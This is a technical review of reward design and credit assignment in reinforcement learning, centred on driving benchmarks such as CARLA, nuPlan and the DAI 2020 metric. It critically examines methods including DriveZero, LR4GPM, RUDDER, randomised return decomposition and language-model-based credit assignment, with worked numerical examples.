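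With the simple reward, the agent caused almost no collisions when driving among copies of itself. Among cars that followed a standard rule-based model, its collision rate was about ten times as high and did not steadily improve with more training. The complex reward produced the same pattern with a larger gap. These results show that an agent can do very well on its reward in training and much worse when other cars behave differently. Since the two rewards differ in several ways, the experiment cannot show which term widened the gap.

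On nuPlan, an agent trained on the simple reward scored only 39 for comfort and 67 overall, while a rule-based planner scored 95 for comfort and 92 overall. Jaeger and colleagues' reward is simple in a different sense, since it has one source of points but many penalties for poor driving.

Distelzweig and colleagues also trained a single network that takes the reward's weights as input, so they could change one weight at a time without retraining. Cutting the collision penalty to a tenth raised the rate of at-fault collisions only from 3.7% to 4.9%. Removing the comfort penalty raised comfort violations from 0.62 to 5.12 per drive, but cutting the lane-alignment weight to about a fiftieth had almost no effect. The size of a weight therefore doesn't reliably predict its influence on behaviour. A calculation like Knox and colleagues' would find that the smaller collision penalty makes far more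 risk acceptable, but this agent's driving changed much less.

*DriveZero* (He, Hu and colleagues, 2026), from the carmaker Xiaomi, again multiplies scores, using six between 0 and 1 for safety, obeying traffic rules and comfort. At each step, the agent receives the product of the six scores divided by 110, the number of steps in a training run. It also receives a separate bonus for reaching the goal, and serious violations bring a penalty and end the run. Multiplication lowers the reward quickly, with six scores of 0.9 giving a product of only 0.53, and the agent cannot easily make up for one poor score with the others.

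As in *CaRL*, the scores are multiplied within each step, so the average depends on whether failures coincide. Suppose two of the scores are each 1 for half the drive and 0 for the other half, while the other four are always 1. The average product is 0.5 if the two fail at the same time and 0 if they fail at different times. Multiplying the averages for the whole drive instead gives 0.25 in both cases.

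The agent scored 95.2 on nuPlan with replayed traffic and 94.3 with reactive traffic, compared with 93.9 and 93.1 for Jaeger and colleagues' best version. It also beat a replay of the human drivers, which scored 93.5 and 80.3. The replay does poorly in reactive traffic because a recorded path cannot adjust to other cars.

*DriveZero* shows that multiplying reward terms within each step can produce a very strong driver, but not that multiplying works better than adding. The agent trained in almost 200,000 simulated worlds at once on 96 processors, for roughly 50 billion steps if every world ran to its full length. That is about 50 times the experience of Jaeger and colleagues' best nuPlan agent. The main ablations, which remove or replace parts of the system to measure their effect, test the camera-based model that learned from this agent, and none replaces the product with a sum.

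## An experiment in learning the reward from a known metric

Even the best hand-written driving rewards rank some imperfect drives differently from the benchmark. Qian and colleagues tried to do without a hand-written reward. Their method, LR4GPM (Learning Rewards for Global Performance Metric), learns a per-step reward from the formula for the final score. It is the most direct attempt to train on a policy-level metric such as DAI's, and they tested it on the DAI metric, among others.

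### What the method maximises

LR4GPM searches for the policy that maximizes ρ(E[ν(η)]), where ν measures each drive η and the aggregation function ρ turns the averages into a score. Qian and colleagues require ρ to be differentiable, but ν can be anything, including a yes or no for whether the drive succeeded.

Many objectives fit this form. For CARLA, ν is the driving score of one route and ρ leaves the average unchanged. For the Sharpe ratio, ν can be the pair of a trader's profit and its square, because ρ can calculate the mean and standard deviation from their averages. For one common model of risk aversion, ν is exp(βR), where R is the return and β is negative, and ρ takes the logarithm and divides by β. With β = −0.2, the earlier gamble on 11 or nothing is worth 2.9, less than the guaranteed 5.

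Kim and colleagues' objective, G(E[F(R)]), has almost the same form. But F takes totals of predefined rewards, while LR4GPM needs no rewards at the start.

### Fitting a reward to the score of twenty drives

The method alternates between two phases. In the first, the policy stays fixed and LR4GPM fits two functions. One is a reward network, a neural network that takes a state and an action and returns a short list of numbers, called a vector reward. The other is a polynomial, written ρ̂, which takes the average return for each number on the list and should reproduce the metric. For a set B of drives, the error to minimise is

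(ρ(average of ν over B) − ρ̂(average learned return over B))²

In the driving experiment, a set contains 20 drives and each update averages the error over 64 sets.

This example uses only the product in the DAI metric, success rate times saved time. If 15 of the 20 drives succeed and the drives use 40% of the permitted time on average, the set scores 0.75 × 0.6 = 0.45. Suppose the reward network has two outputs, whose average returns for this set are currently 0.8 and 0.5, and the polynomial multiplies them. The prediction is 0.40, so the squared error is 0.0025. The update then changes the network's output slightly at every step of all 20 drives to bring the prediction closer to 0.45. The score doesn't show which steps deserved the credit, and it covers about 1,000 decisions, since the appendix lists a trajectory length of 50 steps for driving. The network needs scores from many sets to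 learn that, for instance, sets with more swerving tend to score lower.

This combination can express the product exactly. Let the first output be 1 on a safe arrival and 0 otherwise, and let the second be a small deduction at each step, totalling −1 over the maximum time. If the average returns are u and v, u is the success rate, 1 + v is the share of time saved, and the polynomial u(1 + v) is the product. The impossibility proofs don't apply because the agent no longer maximises a sum of single numbers.

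But a designer could write those two rewards without learning, since the benchmark's formula is public. A learned reward might add earlier feedback, because a network trained on many drives may learn to reward the behaviour that usually leads to an arrival. It can also partly compensate for discounting. Qian and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.99 for driving, which reduces a reward at the fiftieth step to 61% of its value. They fit the discounted returns to the undiscounted metric, so the network can make late rewards larger when the state shows that the drive is nearly over.

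Each round adds only about 20 new drives to the store from which the method draws its sets, so a set normally mixes drives by several versions of the policy. Its averages are therefore those of a mixture policy, which a single reward can't score correctly. The risky and the safe policy from the coin-flip example both score 0.40, and a set with ten drives from each should score 0.45. A single reward has to give the mixed set the average of the values it gives the two policies. Its best fit is 0.417 for all three, while two outputs multiplied together can fit all three exactly.

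### Training the policy on the learned reward

In the second phase, the reward network and the polynomial stay fixed, and the policy learns to maximise the value of ρ̂ at its expected learned returns. Qian and colleagues use a version of PPO in which the critic predicts a separate return for each output of the reward network. When this phase ends, new drives go into the store and the first phase repeats.

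Neither the reward fitting nor the policy training runs to completion. A reward fitted to mediocre driving may be inaccurate for good driving, so there is little point in fitting it perfectly or training a policy on it for long. Recalculating the weights of a non-linear metric during training relies on the same principle, but the weights come from the metric's formula instead of a fitted network.

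### Keeping the two phases stable

The reward changes while the policy learns from it, and changes in the policy alter the drives used to train the reward network. Qian and colleagues found that the basic scheme was not enough and added several techniques, four of which they tested by removing one at a time from the driving experiment.

A sudden change in the reward makes the critic's predictions wrong. LR4GPM therefore keeps an older copy of the reward network, called the target reward network, and gives the agent a weighted average of the old and new rewards. Without the copy, the score fell and varied more between runs. The learning rates are chosen for the same reason. In driving, they are 0.0051 for the reward network, 0.0003 for the critic and 0.0001 for the policy. The policy changes most slowly, so the other two have time to adjust to it.

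Optimistic sampling draws 84 sets of drives, scores each set with the true metric and discards the lowest 20. The reward network is then trained more on the better drives, which are the kind the policy should produce. Without this step, the agent learned more slowly and ended with a much lower score. The remaining scores are still accurate, since each is computed directly from the drives in its set. However, the network learns less about the worst driving, and a car that gets into trouble may need accurate rewards there.

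Each round ends with an optimistic policy update, in which LR4GPM updates the policy on 16 different batches, tests the 16 resulting policies on the true metric with new drives, and keeps the best. Removing this step made little difference early in training but more later. Some of the apparent gain in each round is luck. Qian and colleagues evaluate a policy on five sets, which is 100 drives in this experiment. For a policy that succeeds 90% of the time and uses half the permitted time, the measured success rate then has a standard error of three percentage points, or 0.006 in the DAI score. The best of 16 equally good candidates would therefore appear about 0.011 better than it is.

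This step also bypasses the learned reward. Choosing the best of 16 policies by their true scores is a simple evolutionary search, and it would raise the score even if the reward network were only roughly right. It would also work with a hand-written reward. Qian and colleagues say only that the competitors' rewards were trained with PPO, so part of LR4GPM's lead may come from this selection.

The last device, reward diversity, encourages the outputs of the reward network to differ. If they all became identical, the polynomial would depend on only one average. The method adds a term to the loss based on the squared distance between the returns of each pair of outputs. The printed formula gives this term a plus sign, which would pull the outputs together, so the sign must be a minus. Removing the term lowered the score considerably and made training less stable. Of four ways to measure the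 difference, squared distance worked best and the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which depends on the order of the two outputs, worked worst.

The tests show that the complete system benefits from each device tested, at least in this scenario, but they leave out the two parts that deal with the non-linearity. No run replaced the fitted polynomial with a weighted sum or with the known DAI formula. Qian and colleagues also don't report the number of reward outputs for driving or the degree of the polynomial.

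They also give no figures for how closely the learned reward matched the metric. In *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023) say one advantage of learning a reward and a policy separately is that researchers can evaluate the reward model on its own. That would be easy here, because the experimenters could draw new sets of drives, calculate their true scores and compare them with the polynomial's predictions.

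### Simulated robots and a data centre

Qian and colleagues tested LR4GPM on three kinds of task. They tuned each method on five random seeds, then reran the best settings on 20 new seeds, which guards against settings that were just lucky. They report learning curves but no table of final scores, so the descriptions below rank the methods without giving the margins between them.

| Task | Metric | Compared with | Result for LR4GPM |
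|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, Half-Cheetah, Walker2D | discounted sum of the usual rewards | PPO with the usual rewards | slightly worse, with the largest gap in Walker2D |
| Reacher | discounted sum of the usual rewards | PPO with the usual rewards | better |
| Network control | log throughput − log delay | PPO with a hand-written reward; one learned reward per quantity | better than both, but slower to converge |
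| Driving in SMARTS | DAI metric | PPO with the rewards of the competition's winner and runner-up; one learned reward; REINFORCE | better than all four |

The first four tasks use MuJoCo, a physics simulator. In three of them, a legged figure has to move forward, and in Reacher, a two-jointed arm has to bring its fingertip to a target. The metric is an ordinary return, so ρ has no effect and the reward network has a single output. LR4GPM is given only the totals, whereas PPO receives the reward at every step. Coming close to PPO after a million steps is a good result, since LR4GPM had to reconstruct information that PPO received directly.

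The exception is Reacher, where LR4GPM did better than PPO. Qian and colleagues attribute this to Reacher's sparse reward (one that is almost always zero), which their method replaced with a denser one. Their appendix, however, defines Reacher's reward as a penalty for distance from the target plus a penalty for effort, which gives the arm feedback at every step. If they used this definition, sparseness can't explain the result, and the cause may be how the learned reward distributes credit between steps, or the choice of the best of eight candidate policies at the end of each round. Either way, the metric in Reacher is linear, so LR4GPM can beat standard training for reasons unrelated to non-linearity.

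The network task uses Iroko, a simulator of a data centre network. A central controller decides what percentage of the maximum bandwidth each computer may use. The metric is log(throughput) − log(delay), so doubling the throughput exactly offsets doubling the delay. Iroko's designers wrote the hand-written reward, which increases with bandwidth use and includes penalties for the square of the queue lengths and for unequal allocation. Qian and colleagues tried several weights for the queue penalty and used the best.

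Unequal allocation does not affect the metric. An agent trained on the hand-written reward accepts some loss of throughput or some extra delay in exchange for fairness, which does not improve its score. This may account for part of LR4GPM's lead. Fairness may still matter to the people who share the network, and a method that optimises the metric exactly will ignore it.

The non-linearity in this task is also milder than it looks. The metric ranks policies by the ratio of throughput to delay, and a mixture's ratio always lies between the ratios of its parts, so unlike the DAI product, this metric never ranks a mixture above both of the policies it combines. For example, if one policy has a throughput of 4 and a delay of 2, its ratio is 2, and if another has 9 and 6, its ratio is 1.5. An equal mixture has 6.5 and 4, a ratio of about 1.6. If the first policy is the best available, a fixed reward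 of throughput minus twice the delay also makes it optimal, since it gets 0 and every policy with a lower ratio gets less. But a designer has to know the best ratio in advance to choose the factor of two.

The other baseline in the network task learns one reward for throughput and another for delay, then combines them with the known formula. It handles the non-linearity as well as LR4GPM does, but it performed worse than LR4GPM and about as well as the hand-written reward. The way LR4GPM learns its rewards therefore seems to matter, in addition to the form of the aggregation function.

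### Driving against the rewards of the competition's winners

The DAI 2020 competition ran from August to October 2020 on the simulator introduced in *SMARTS* (2020). It had two tracks. In the first, one car drove long routes through junctions, merges and roundabouts among other traffic. In the second, several cars sharing one policy had to complete short tasks such as joining a motorway. The organisers provided a default reward, essentially the distance travelled along the route with optional penalties for events such as collisions. According to Qian and colleagues, this reward led to poor scores on the metric, and many participants put a lot of effort into designing a better reward.

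The paper's experiment uses the single-car setting on a loop-shaped course. LR4GPM scored higher than PPO trained on either the winner's or the runner-up's reward, although both PPO agents also did well. It also beat a version of the method with a single learned reward, and REINFORCE, an older policy-gradient algorithm, applied directly to the metric.

Qian and colleagues describe this as outperforming the winner of the competition, but their experiment compared only the reward functions. They trained their own policy on the winner's reward, and the winning entry may also have differed in its learning algorithm, the information it gave the policy or its choice of actions. The winner also may not have had the highest score, because DAI 2020 announced in its call for entries that an academic committee would decide the final ranking from the leaderboard scores, the technical merits of the solutions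 and the quality of the teams' presentations. No public list of the final scores seems to exist, so nobody can compare LR4GPM's score with the original leaderboard.

The comparison of rewards is still informative, because competitors with cash prizes at stake had two months to design rewards for this metric, and a method that started from the formula alone produced a better one. For driving, Qian and colleagues replaced the simple search over settings with an automatic tool because they considered the competitors' rewards strong. They report tuning the baselines as well, but the appendix lists the tuned driving settings only for LR4GPM.

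### Did the single reward fail because the metric is non-linear?

Qian and colleagues conclude that the single learned reward did worse because a sum of rewards cannot express the metric, and they present the experiments as evidence against the reward hypothesis. They are right that a sum cannot express the metric, since the DAI product violates the independence axiom, but it is less certain that this caused the lower score.

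The unavoidable error of a single reward is small because only the product is non-linear, and it has a weight of 0.4. In the example with the risky policy, the safe policy and the mixed set, the best single reward is wrong by at most 0.033 on the product, or 0.013 on the full metric. The error is even smaller among good policies. If x is the success rate and y the share of time saved, the weighted sum 0.5x + 0.9y − 0.45 is within 0.01 of xy for all policies that succeed on 80% to 100% of drives and save 40% to 60% of the time. That is an error of at most 0.004 on the full metric. Over the whole range of possible policies, a fixed weighted sum can be wrong by 0.1 on the full metric, so the non-linearity could matter more early in training.

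But the single learned reward can change during training. Qian and colleagues say their alternatives use a training scheme similar to LR4GPM's, which refits the reward as the policy changes. Refitting can keep the reward's weights locally correct, and small policy steps with such weights improve a non-linear metric.

The winner's and the runner-up's hand-written rewards also give the agent a single number per step, and policies trained on them did well. A single number per step is therefore compatible with a good score on this metric, whatever limited the single learned reward.

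REINFORCE, by contrast, uses the metric itself, yet it did poorly. Its only feedback is a score for a batch of whole drives, so it can separate good decisions from bad ones in the same batch only by averaging over a great deal of driving. The agent's difficulty was in learning from this feedback, and expressing the metric exactly did not help with that.

The appendix describes two other attempts. One trained a network to predict the metric directly from a state and an action. This requires many drives from each state, so the simulator must be able to restart from any state. The other learned a single reward and a separate discount factor for each time step. Neither approximated the non-linear metric well. The second could not have expressed it, because the coin-flip argument holds for any discounting.

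A cleaner test would keep everything in LR4GPM the same but replace the polynomial with a weighted sum. The reward network would still have several outputs, but their weighted sum would amount to a single reward. A second test would replace the product in the DAI metric with a sum of success and saved time, then retrain all the methods. If LR4GPM kept its lead over the single learned reward on that linear metric, something other than non-linearity would have to explain it, such as the additional outputs or the reward diversity term. Without either test, the driving result is consistent with the theory but adds little evidence for it.

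### The advantage formula

The way LR4GPM turns learned returns into policy updates may itself cost some performance. PPO subtracts the critic's prediction from the return, and Qian and colleagues apply the polynomial to both parts:

advantage at step t = ρ̂(average return from step t onwards) − ρ̂(critic's prediction at step t)

The exact rule, as written by Ganesh and Aggarwal, weights each separate advantage by the corresponding derivative of the aggregation function, evaluated at the expected returns of whole episodes. The two rules agree in ordinary reinforcement learning, where ρ̂ leaves the return unchanged, but for a product they can rank actions differently.

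Suppose a policy succeeds on 90% of its drives, uses 60% of the permitted time, and faces its only risk at a junction near the end. If u is the success rate and v is minus the share of time used, the metric is u(1 + v). The exact weights are 1 − 0.6 = 0.4 on success and 0.9 on time throughout the drive. At the junction, the rest of the drive uses only 5% of the permitted time, so the polynomial uses v = −0.05. It therefore gives success a weight of 0.95 instead of 0.4, while the weight on time is still 0.9.

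Suppose that waiting for a larger gap would raise the success rate by one percentage point and use an extra 0.6% of the permitted time. Under the exact weights, waiting changes the metric by 0.0040 − 0.0054 = −0.0014, so the car should go. The formula instead gives a gain of 0.0095 − 0.0054 = +0.0041, so the car learns to wait. The polynomial is meant for the totals of a whole drive, so applying it to the rest of the drive leaves out the time already used.

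Another problem with the first term is that, as printed, it averages over all the drives in the batch, so every drive gets the same value at a given step. If a batch has 20 drives and one car's decision to brake raises its return by 0.2, the average rises by only 0.01, and the other 19 cars get the same credit. The remaining differences between drives come from the critic's prediction, which depends on the state and not on the action. Before PPO's clipping, these differences cancel out over many updates. The remaining signal points in a useful direction, but it is a twentieth of its usual size, without a matching reduction in noise.

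Using each drive's own return in the first term would restore the signal but change the objective, because the polynomial would then multiply success and saved time within each drive. This gives the trajectory-level version of the metric.

Qian and colleagues considered one alternative, from an earlier paper that Weng co-authored. *Learning Fair Policies in Multiobjective (Deep) Reinforcement Learning (2020)* applies the aggregation function to a list of PPO objectives, each calculated from the advantages for one reward. Qian and colleagues argue that this would make no sense for a general metric. For example, if the metric is a product, an action that is worse than average for both success and time, with advantages of −0.1 and −0.2, would get a positive value of +0.02. The exact rule avoids this by adding the weighted advantages, which for the policy above gives 0.4 × (−0.1) + 0.9 × (−0.2)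 = −0.22.

LR4GPM could use the exact rule with few changes, because its critic already predicts a separate return for each output and the derivatives of a polynomial are easy to calculate. However, the method would not be guaranteed to reach the best policy, since the DAI metric is not concave. Even for concave metrics, the number of drives that *Joint Optimization of Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning with Policy Gradient Based Algorithm* requires for its guarantee grows with the fourth power of the number of objectives, so doubling the outputs of the reward network would multiply the required drives by 16.

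The method scored well despite these problems. The code may use a different formula from the printed one, or the choice among 16 candidates may have made up for poor updates. Readers could check the formula in the code, which Qian and colleagues promised to release after publication.

### How far the result extends

Qian and colleagues assume that the form of the metric is known, but their algorithm seems to need only the metric's scores. It calculates the true score of each set of drives and fits the polynomial to those scores, but never takes a derivative of the true formula. An evaluator that returned only a score for each set might therefore be enough. Qian and colleagues did not test this, and a metric with sharp thresholds could be hard for a polynomial to fit.

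The need for a simulator is harder to remove. Selection alone takes 1,600 drives per round if each of the 16 candidates gets the full 100-drive evaluation. Early in training, many of these drives end in crashes, so nobody could run this procedure on real roads. Optimistic sampling needs fewer new drives because it reuses stored ones.

The driving result also comes from only one course and one car. The DAI 2020 competition listed generalisation among the abilities it would evaluate, and its second track covered ramps, double merges, T-junctions, crossroads and roundabouts. A reward network trained on the loop might give misleading rewards on a new map, where a hand-written reward for distance would still work. Qian and colleagues leave the extension to several cars for future work.

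Nobody appears to have published an independent replication of LR4GPM since 2023, and few papers cite it. Kaufmann and colleagues do, but they cover rewards learned from human judgements, such as a choice between two recorded behaviours. Both methods alternate between fitting a reward and training a policy on it. Unlike learning from human judgements, LR4GPM needs a written metric, but it can then score any number of drives without asking anyone.

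*Global Reinforcement Learning* (2024) also deals with rewards defined for whole trajectories, but it takes those rewards as given and analyses how close its algorithms come to the best policy. It distinguishes negative interactions, where visiting one state lowers the value of visiting another, from positive ones, and links its guarantee of closeness to curvature, a measure of how far the reward departs from a sum. LR4GPM has no comparable measure, so a designer has to run the method on a new metric to find out whether it works.

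## Experiments that divide up an episode's score or search for a better reward

LR4GPM fits its rewards to the scores of whole sets of drives. Many other methods also work from a score without using its formula. Some spread an episode's score over its steps, so that the agent gets feedback before the end. Others train an agent on a candidate reward and keep the reward if the agent scores well. Spreading a score requires a separate score for each drive, as in CARLA. Testing rewards also works for the DAI metric, because the experimenter can score a trained agent on as many drives as the metric requires.

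### Rewards from changes in a forecast

A network can forecast the final score during a drive, and each change in the forecast can serve as a reward. Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues (2018) introduced this method in *RUDDER*. Their forecaster is an LSTM, a neural network that carries a memory from step to step. *Visual Causal-chain Bookmarking* (2026) gives the LSTM's training loss, which combines the error of the last forecast with the average error of the forecasts at all steps. Including every step trains the network to detect early what will matter later.

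Suppose a car has to pass three junctions and currently passes each with probability ½. The score is 1 if it passes all three and 0 otherwise, so it is a product of three factors, one per junction. A perfect forecast of the score is 0.25 after one pass, 0.5 after two and 1 after three. If each reward is the change in this forecast, starting from zero, a car that passes all three junctions earns 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5. If it fails at the third junction, the last reward is −0.5 and the total is 0. If it fails at the first, every reward is 0.

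The rewards telescope, like the CARLA reward that equals the change in the score so far. That reward requires the metric's formula, while a forecaster requires only the final scores of past drives. A forecast also reflects mistakes sooner. A collision at the start line would lower a good forecast immediately, but it brings no immediate penalty under the CARLA reward.

Arjona-Medina and colleagues prove that the optimal policies stay the same if the rewards in every episode still add up to the original score. Because forecasts contain errors, they add a final reward that makes up any difference between the sum of the rewards and the score. They also show that in the best division of the score, each reward equals, on average, the change in expected return from one step to the next. The expected sum of all later rewards is then zero. In the example, a car that has passed the first junction is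 as likely to gain 0.25 at the second as to lose 0.25. The agent can therefore evaluate an action by its average immediate reward, without predicting the rest of the drive. This is true only for the policy that produced the forecasts, so the forecaster has to keep learning as the policy changes.

Passing the third junction earns 0.50 after two passes and nothing after a failure, so this reward is not Markov unless the state records earlier failures. But if the last state lists all the infractions, the network that predicts the score can do so from that state alone and give the earlier steps no credit. Arjona-Medina and colleagues call this the explaining-away problem. To avoid it, they feed the network the differences between successive states, in which an infraction shows up only when it happens.

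The RUDDER paper tests its method on three small artificial tasks and on Atari games. One of the small tasks has a bomb on a 31-by-31 grid. Visiting the bomb brings a reward of 1,000 with probability ½, but only at the end of the episode, and every step towards it brings a small penalty. RUDDER learned this task faster than standard methods at every delay tested, and its lead grew as the delay increased.

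The Atari results were closer. Arjona-Medina and colleagues trained PPO with and without RUDDER on 52 games, using three random seeds. RUDDER learned faster on 32 games and had the higher final score on 29. If the two methods were equally good, RUDDER would lead on at least 29 games about a quarter of the time. The clearest gains came in four games chosen for their delayed rewards, including Bowling, where the score arrives long after the throw. The LSTM has trouble with very long sequences, so the team trained it on 500-frame pieces, much shorter than a CARLA route.

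### Fitting a sum to the total

A simpler method drops the forecast and looks for Markov rewards whose sum matches the score. Efroni, Merlis and Mannor (2020) analysed it in *Reinforcement Learning with Trajectory Feedback*, with driving as one of their examples. A person can grade a whole drive but would not want to grade every moment of it. The method chooses a reward function r that minimises the average of

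(score − sum of r(s, a) over the episode)²

If the score is a sum of per-step rewards, each episode gives one equation about the unknown rewards, and enough varied episodes determine every policy's return. But fitting a sum to a score that is a product leaves an error, however much data the designer collects. In the three-junction example, with all eight combinations of passes and failures equally common, the best fit gives 1/6 for a pass and −1/12 for a failure.

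| Junctions passed | True score | Sum of fitted rewards | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 0.50 | −0.50 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.25 | +0.25 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.25 |

The mean squared error is 0.0625, which is 57% of the variance of the score. The fitted rewards can also rank policies wrongly. A policy that passes all three junctions on half its drives and none on the other half has a true average score of 0.5 and an average fitted return of 0.125. A policy that always passes exactly two has a true average score of 0 and an average fitted return of 0.25.

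Refitting during training makes the error less harmful. If the car now passes each junction 90% of the time, the new fit predicts a score of 0.97 for three passes and 0.16 for two, so the fitted reward is 0.81 higher for passing a junction than for failing it. This is exactly the rate at which the true average score rises as the car gets better at one junction, because the chance of passing the other two is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. A small update based on the fitted rewards is therefore in the right direction, at least when the results at the three junctions are independent. Recording earlier failures in the state would remove the error altogether, because the reward could then be 1 for completing a perfect drive and 0 otherwise.

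*Learning Long-Term Reward Redistribution via Randomized Return Decomposition* (Ren, Guo and colleagues, 2021) speeds up the fit for long episodes. Instead of calculating the rewards of all 1,000 steps for every update, it draws 64 steps at random, averages their rewards and multiplies by 1,000 to estimate the total. The estimate is right on average, but it varies with the steps drawn. This variation increases the squared error, so training favours rewards that are nearly equal throughout an episode. If only one step is drawn, each step's reward becomes an equal share of the episode's score, averaged over all episodes that contain the step. Researchers had already used this rule as a separate method, called uniform redistribution.

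A preference for smooth rewards could be a drawback for driving. Suppose a collision lowers a drive's score by 40 points, clean drives fix the rewards of ordinary steps, and the network can lower the reward only at the moment of impact. A sample of 64 steps out of 1,000 usually misses that moment, and when the sample includes it, the estimate multiplies the penalty by almost 16. The best compromise between these two cases is a penalty of about 2.6 points, only 6.4% of the true loss. In practice, the network could spread the rest of the penalty over the steps before and after the crash, if they look different from ordinary driving, but that would make it harder to tell which action caused the crash.

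Ren and colleagues tested randomised return decomposition on simulated walking and running robots, with episodes of up to 1,000 steps and 30 runs per curve. The agent received the sum of the simulator's usual rewards only at the end of each episode. Agents trained with the method generally learned faster and reached higher scores than those trained with RUDDER or uniform redistribution. The method also did better in most environments than a version without the preference for smooth rewards. But every score was a sum, so the experiments did not test how well the method works when the score is a product. Ren and colleagues left non-linear decompositions to future work. Four years later, *Reward Redistribution via Gaussian Process Likelihood Estimation* (2025) still described the additive form as a common assumption.

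### How much one score per episode can teach

Theorists have worked out how much data an agent needs if it sees only each episode's score. They often measure regret, the total shortfall compared with always using the best policy. Efroni and colleagues proved that when the score is a sum of per-step rewards, regret grows with the square root of the number of episodes, so four times as many episodes halve the average shortfall per episode. *Near-Optimal Regret in Linear MDPs with Aggregate Bandit Feedback* (2024) obtained the same growth rate for problems in which known features describe the states. In *Adapting to Stochastic and Adversarial Losses in Episodic MDPs* (2025), Ito, Jamieson and colleagues reduced the growth to logarithmic when the losses follow a fixed distribution and the agent knows how its actions change the state.

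Other results concern learning from a fixed set of recorded episodes. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) finds that per-step rewards are largely unnecessary when the score is a sum. If the recordings cover the situations and actions that matter, learning from totals takes more data than learning from per-step rewards by at most a polynomial factor in the episode's length. *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (Ren and Xie, 2026) gives a more exact comparison. With H steps per episode and a permitted shortfall of ε, an agent learning from totals needs on the order of H⁴/ε² episodes, while the known lower limit with per-step rewards is H³/ε².

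Scores that are products can be far harder to learn from. Ren and Xie consider a score that is 1 if every step succeeds and 0 otherwise, as in the junction example. Suppose one of two actions is right at each step, and the recordings contain both equally often. Nearly every recorded episode then scores 0, and a 0 does not show how many actions were wrong or which ones. Any method needs at least 2^(H−2) episodes of H steps to guarantee an expected shortfall below 1/8, which is 262,144 episodes when H is 20. This is a worst case, and recordings in which most drives succeed would avoid it.

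Ren and Xie also show that some non-linear scores remain learnable if the designer knows how the per-step values combine. Learning is harder when very different per-step values produce almost the same score. CARLA's score is fairly easy to learn in this respect because its penalty never reaches zero. Dividing route completion by the driving score gives 1 plus the sum of the infraction coefficients. For the 800-metre drive, 80 / 38.1 − 1 = 1.10, which is 0.70 for the collision plus 0.40 for the red light. A designer who knew the form of the penalty but not its coefficients could recover them with an ordinary fit to this ratio, then build an exact reward with memory.

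An agent that gathers its own data also has to choose where to explore. Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, prove that such an agent can learn efficiently from summed scores under standard assumptions. Their algorithm chooses the reward function and the value estimates together. They show with a worst-case example that fitting the reward first and then exploring according to it can fail, because an inaccurate reward may keep the agent away from the episodes that would correct it. Return decomposition also fits the reward separately, so it could fail in the same way.

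Chatterji, Pacchiano and colleagues (2021), in *On the Theory of Reinforcement Learning with Once-per-Episode Feedback*, study an even weaker signal, a single "good" or "bad" for each episode. The probability of a "good" is an S-shaped function of a sum over the episode's steps. Their algorithm's regret again grows with the square root of the number of episodes. The best policy may have to remember the past, because extra care helps a borderline drive much more than one that is already almost certain to pass.

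### Credit from language models

Language models bring knowledge about which steps are likely to matter. In *Latent Reward*, Qu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4o to write code that turns the state into a few relevant quantities. For a humanoid robot that has to stand up, these included height, safe control and stability. The team then trained a small network to turn the quantities into per-step rewards that add up to the episode's score. On this task, the code reduced the state from 376 numbers to about 6, and the average correlation between these numbers and the true per-step reward rose from 0.20 to 0.49. Before the team added an automatic check, only 40% of the generated programs ran.

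The method beat earlier decomposition methods on simulated robots and on games with up to 30 agents. On some tasks it even beat training on the true per-step rewards. It still fits the episode's score as a sum, so when the score is a product it has the same error as in the junction example, unless the code keeps a record of earlier steps.

Since then, researchers have applied these ideas to the training of language models themselves, which often receive one score for a long answer. *RREDCoT* (Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2026) adapts RUDDER to models that reason in writing before they answer. The usual method, GRPO, gives every word of the reasoning the same credit. *RREDCoT* instead divides the reasoning into segments and calculates, after each one, the probability the model assigns to the correct answer and to a reference solution. A segment gets more credit if it raises these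 probabilities.

| Mathematics test | Before training | GRPO | RREDCoT |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 69.2% | 85.0% | 90.8% |
| AIME 2025 | 42.9% | 60.0% | 58.3% |
| AIME 2026 | 26.7% | 44.2% | 47.5% |
| MATH-500 | 78.1% | 80.4% | 82.3% |

Each AIME test has 30 questions, so even the largest gap between the two methods is less than two questions. RREDCoT also used 1.5 to 2 times as much computing power as GRPO, which might have closed part of the gap if it had used the same amount.

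Several other methods move credit between steps while keeping the total fixed. *Beyond Temporal Proximity* (2026) moves reward to the events cited in an explanation of the outcome, however long ago they happened. *What Makes a Social Agent's Interactions Effective?* (2026) gives a conversational agent credit for each turn that raises an estimate of success, and gives the last turn the rest of the score. *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (2026) uses Shapley values, a game-theory rule for dividing a joint result fairly. The shares add up to the difference between the actual outcome and the outcome under a baseline policy. If the baseline fails all three junctions, each pass in a perfect drive gets a third of the credit.

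In a driving experiment from *Are LLMs The Way Forward?* (2025), a language model rates each decision from 0 to 10, and the agent receives a reward based on this rating in addition to its usual one. The model is instructed to favour avoiding collisions, a speed of about 30 metres per second and smooth driving. The added rewards need not cancel out over a drive, so they can change both the total reward and which policy is best, like the unsafe shaping that Knox and colleagues found in hand-written rewards.

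### Judging a reward by the agent it produces

The methods so far try to reproduce the score. Satinder Singh, Richard Lewis, Andrew Barto and Jonathan Sorg proposed a different standard around 2010, known as the optimal reward problem. The best reward is the one that makes a particular agent behave best according to the designer's own objective:

best reward = the R that maximises J(policy the agent learns from R)

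The performance metric J can be the DAI product or anything else the designer can measure. The reward does not have to rank policies as J does, as long as training on it produces a good policy, and it can even be better for training than J itself. Suppose J gives credit only for arriving, and the agent plans just ten seconds ahead. Unless the destination is close, every plan scores zero, so the agent has no reason to drive. A reward for each metre towards the destination fixes this. An agent that plans the whole route would not need that reward, so the best reward depends on the agent as well as the task. *Episodic Return Decomposition by Difference of Implicitly Assigned Sub-Trajectory Reward* (2023) describes uniform redistribution as an intuitive solution to the problem of credit that comes only at the end.

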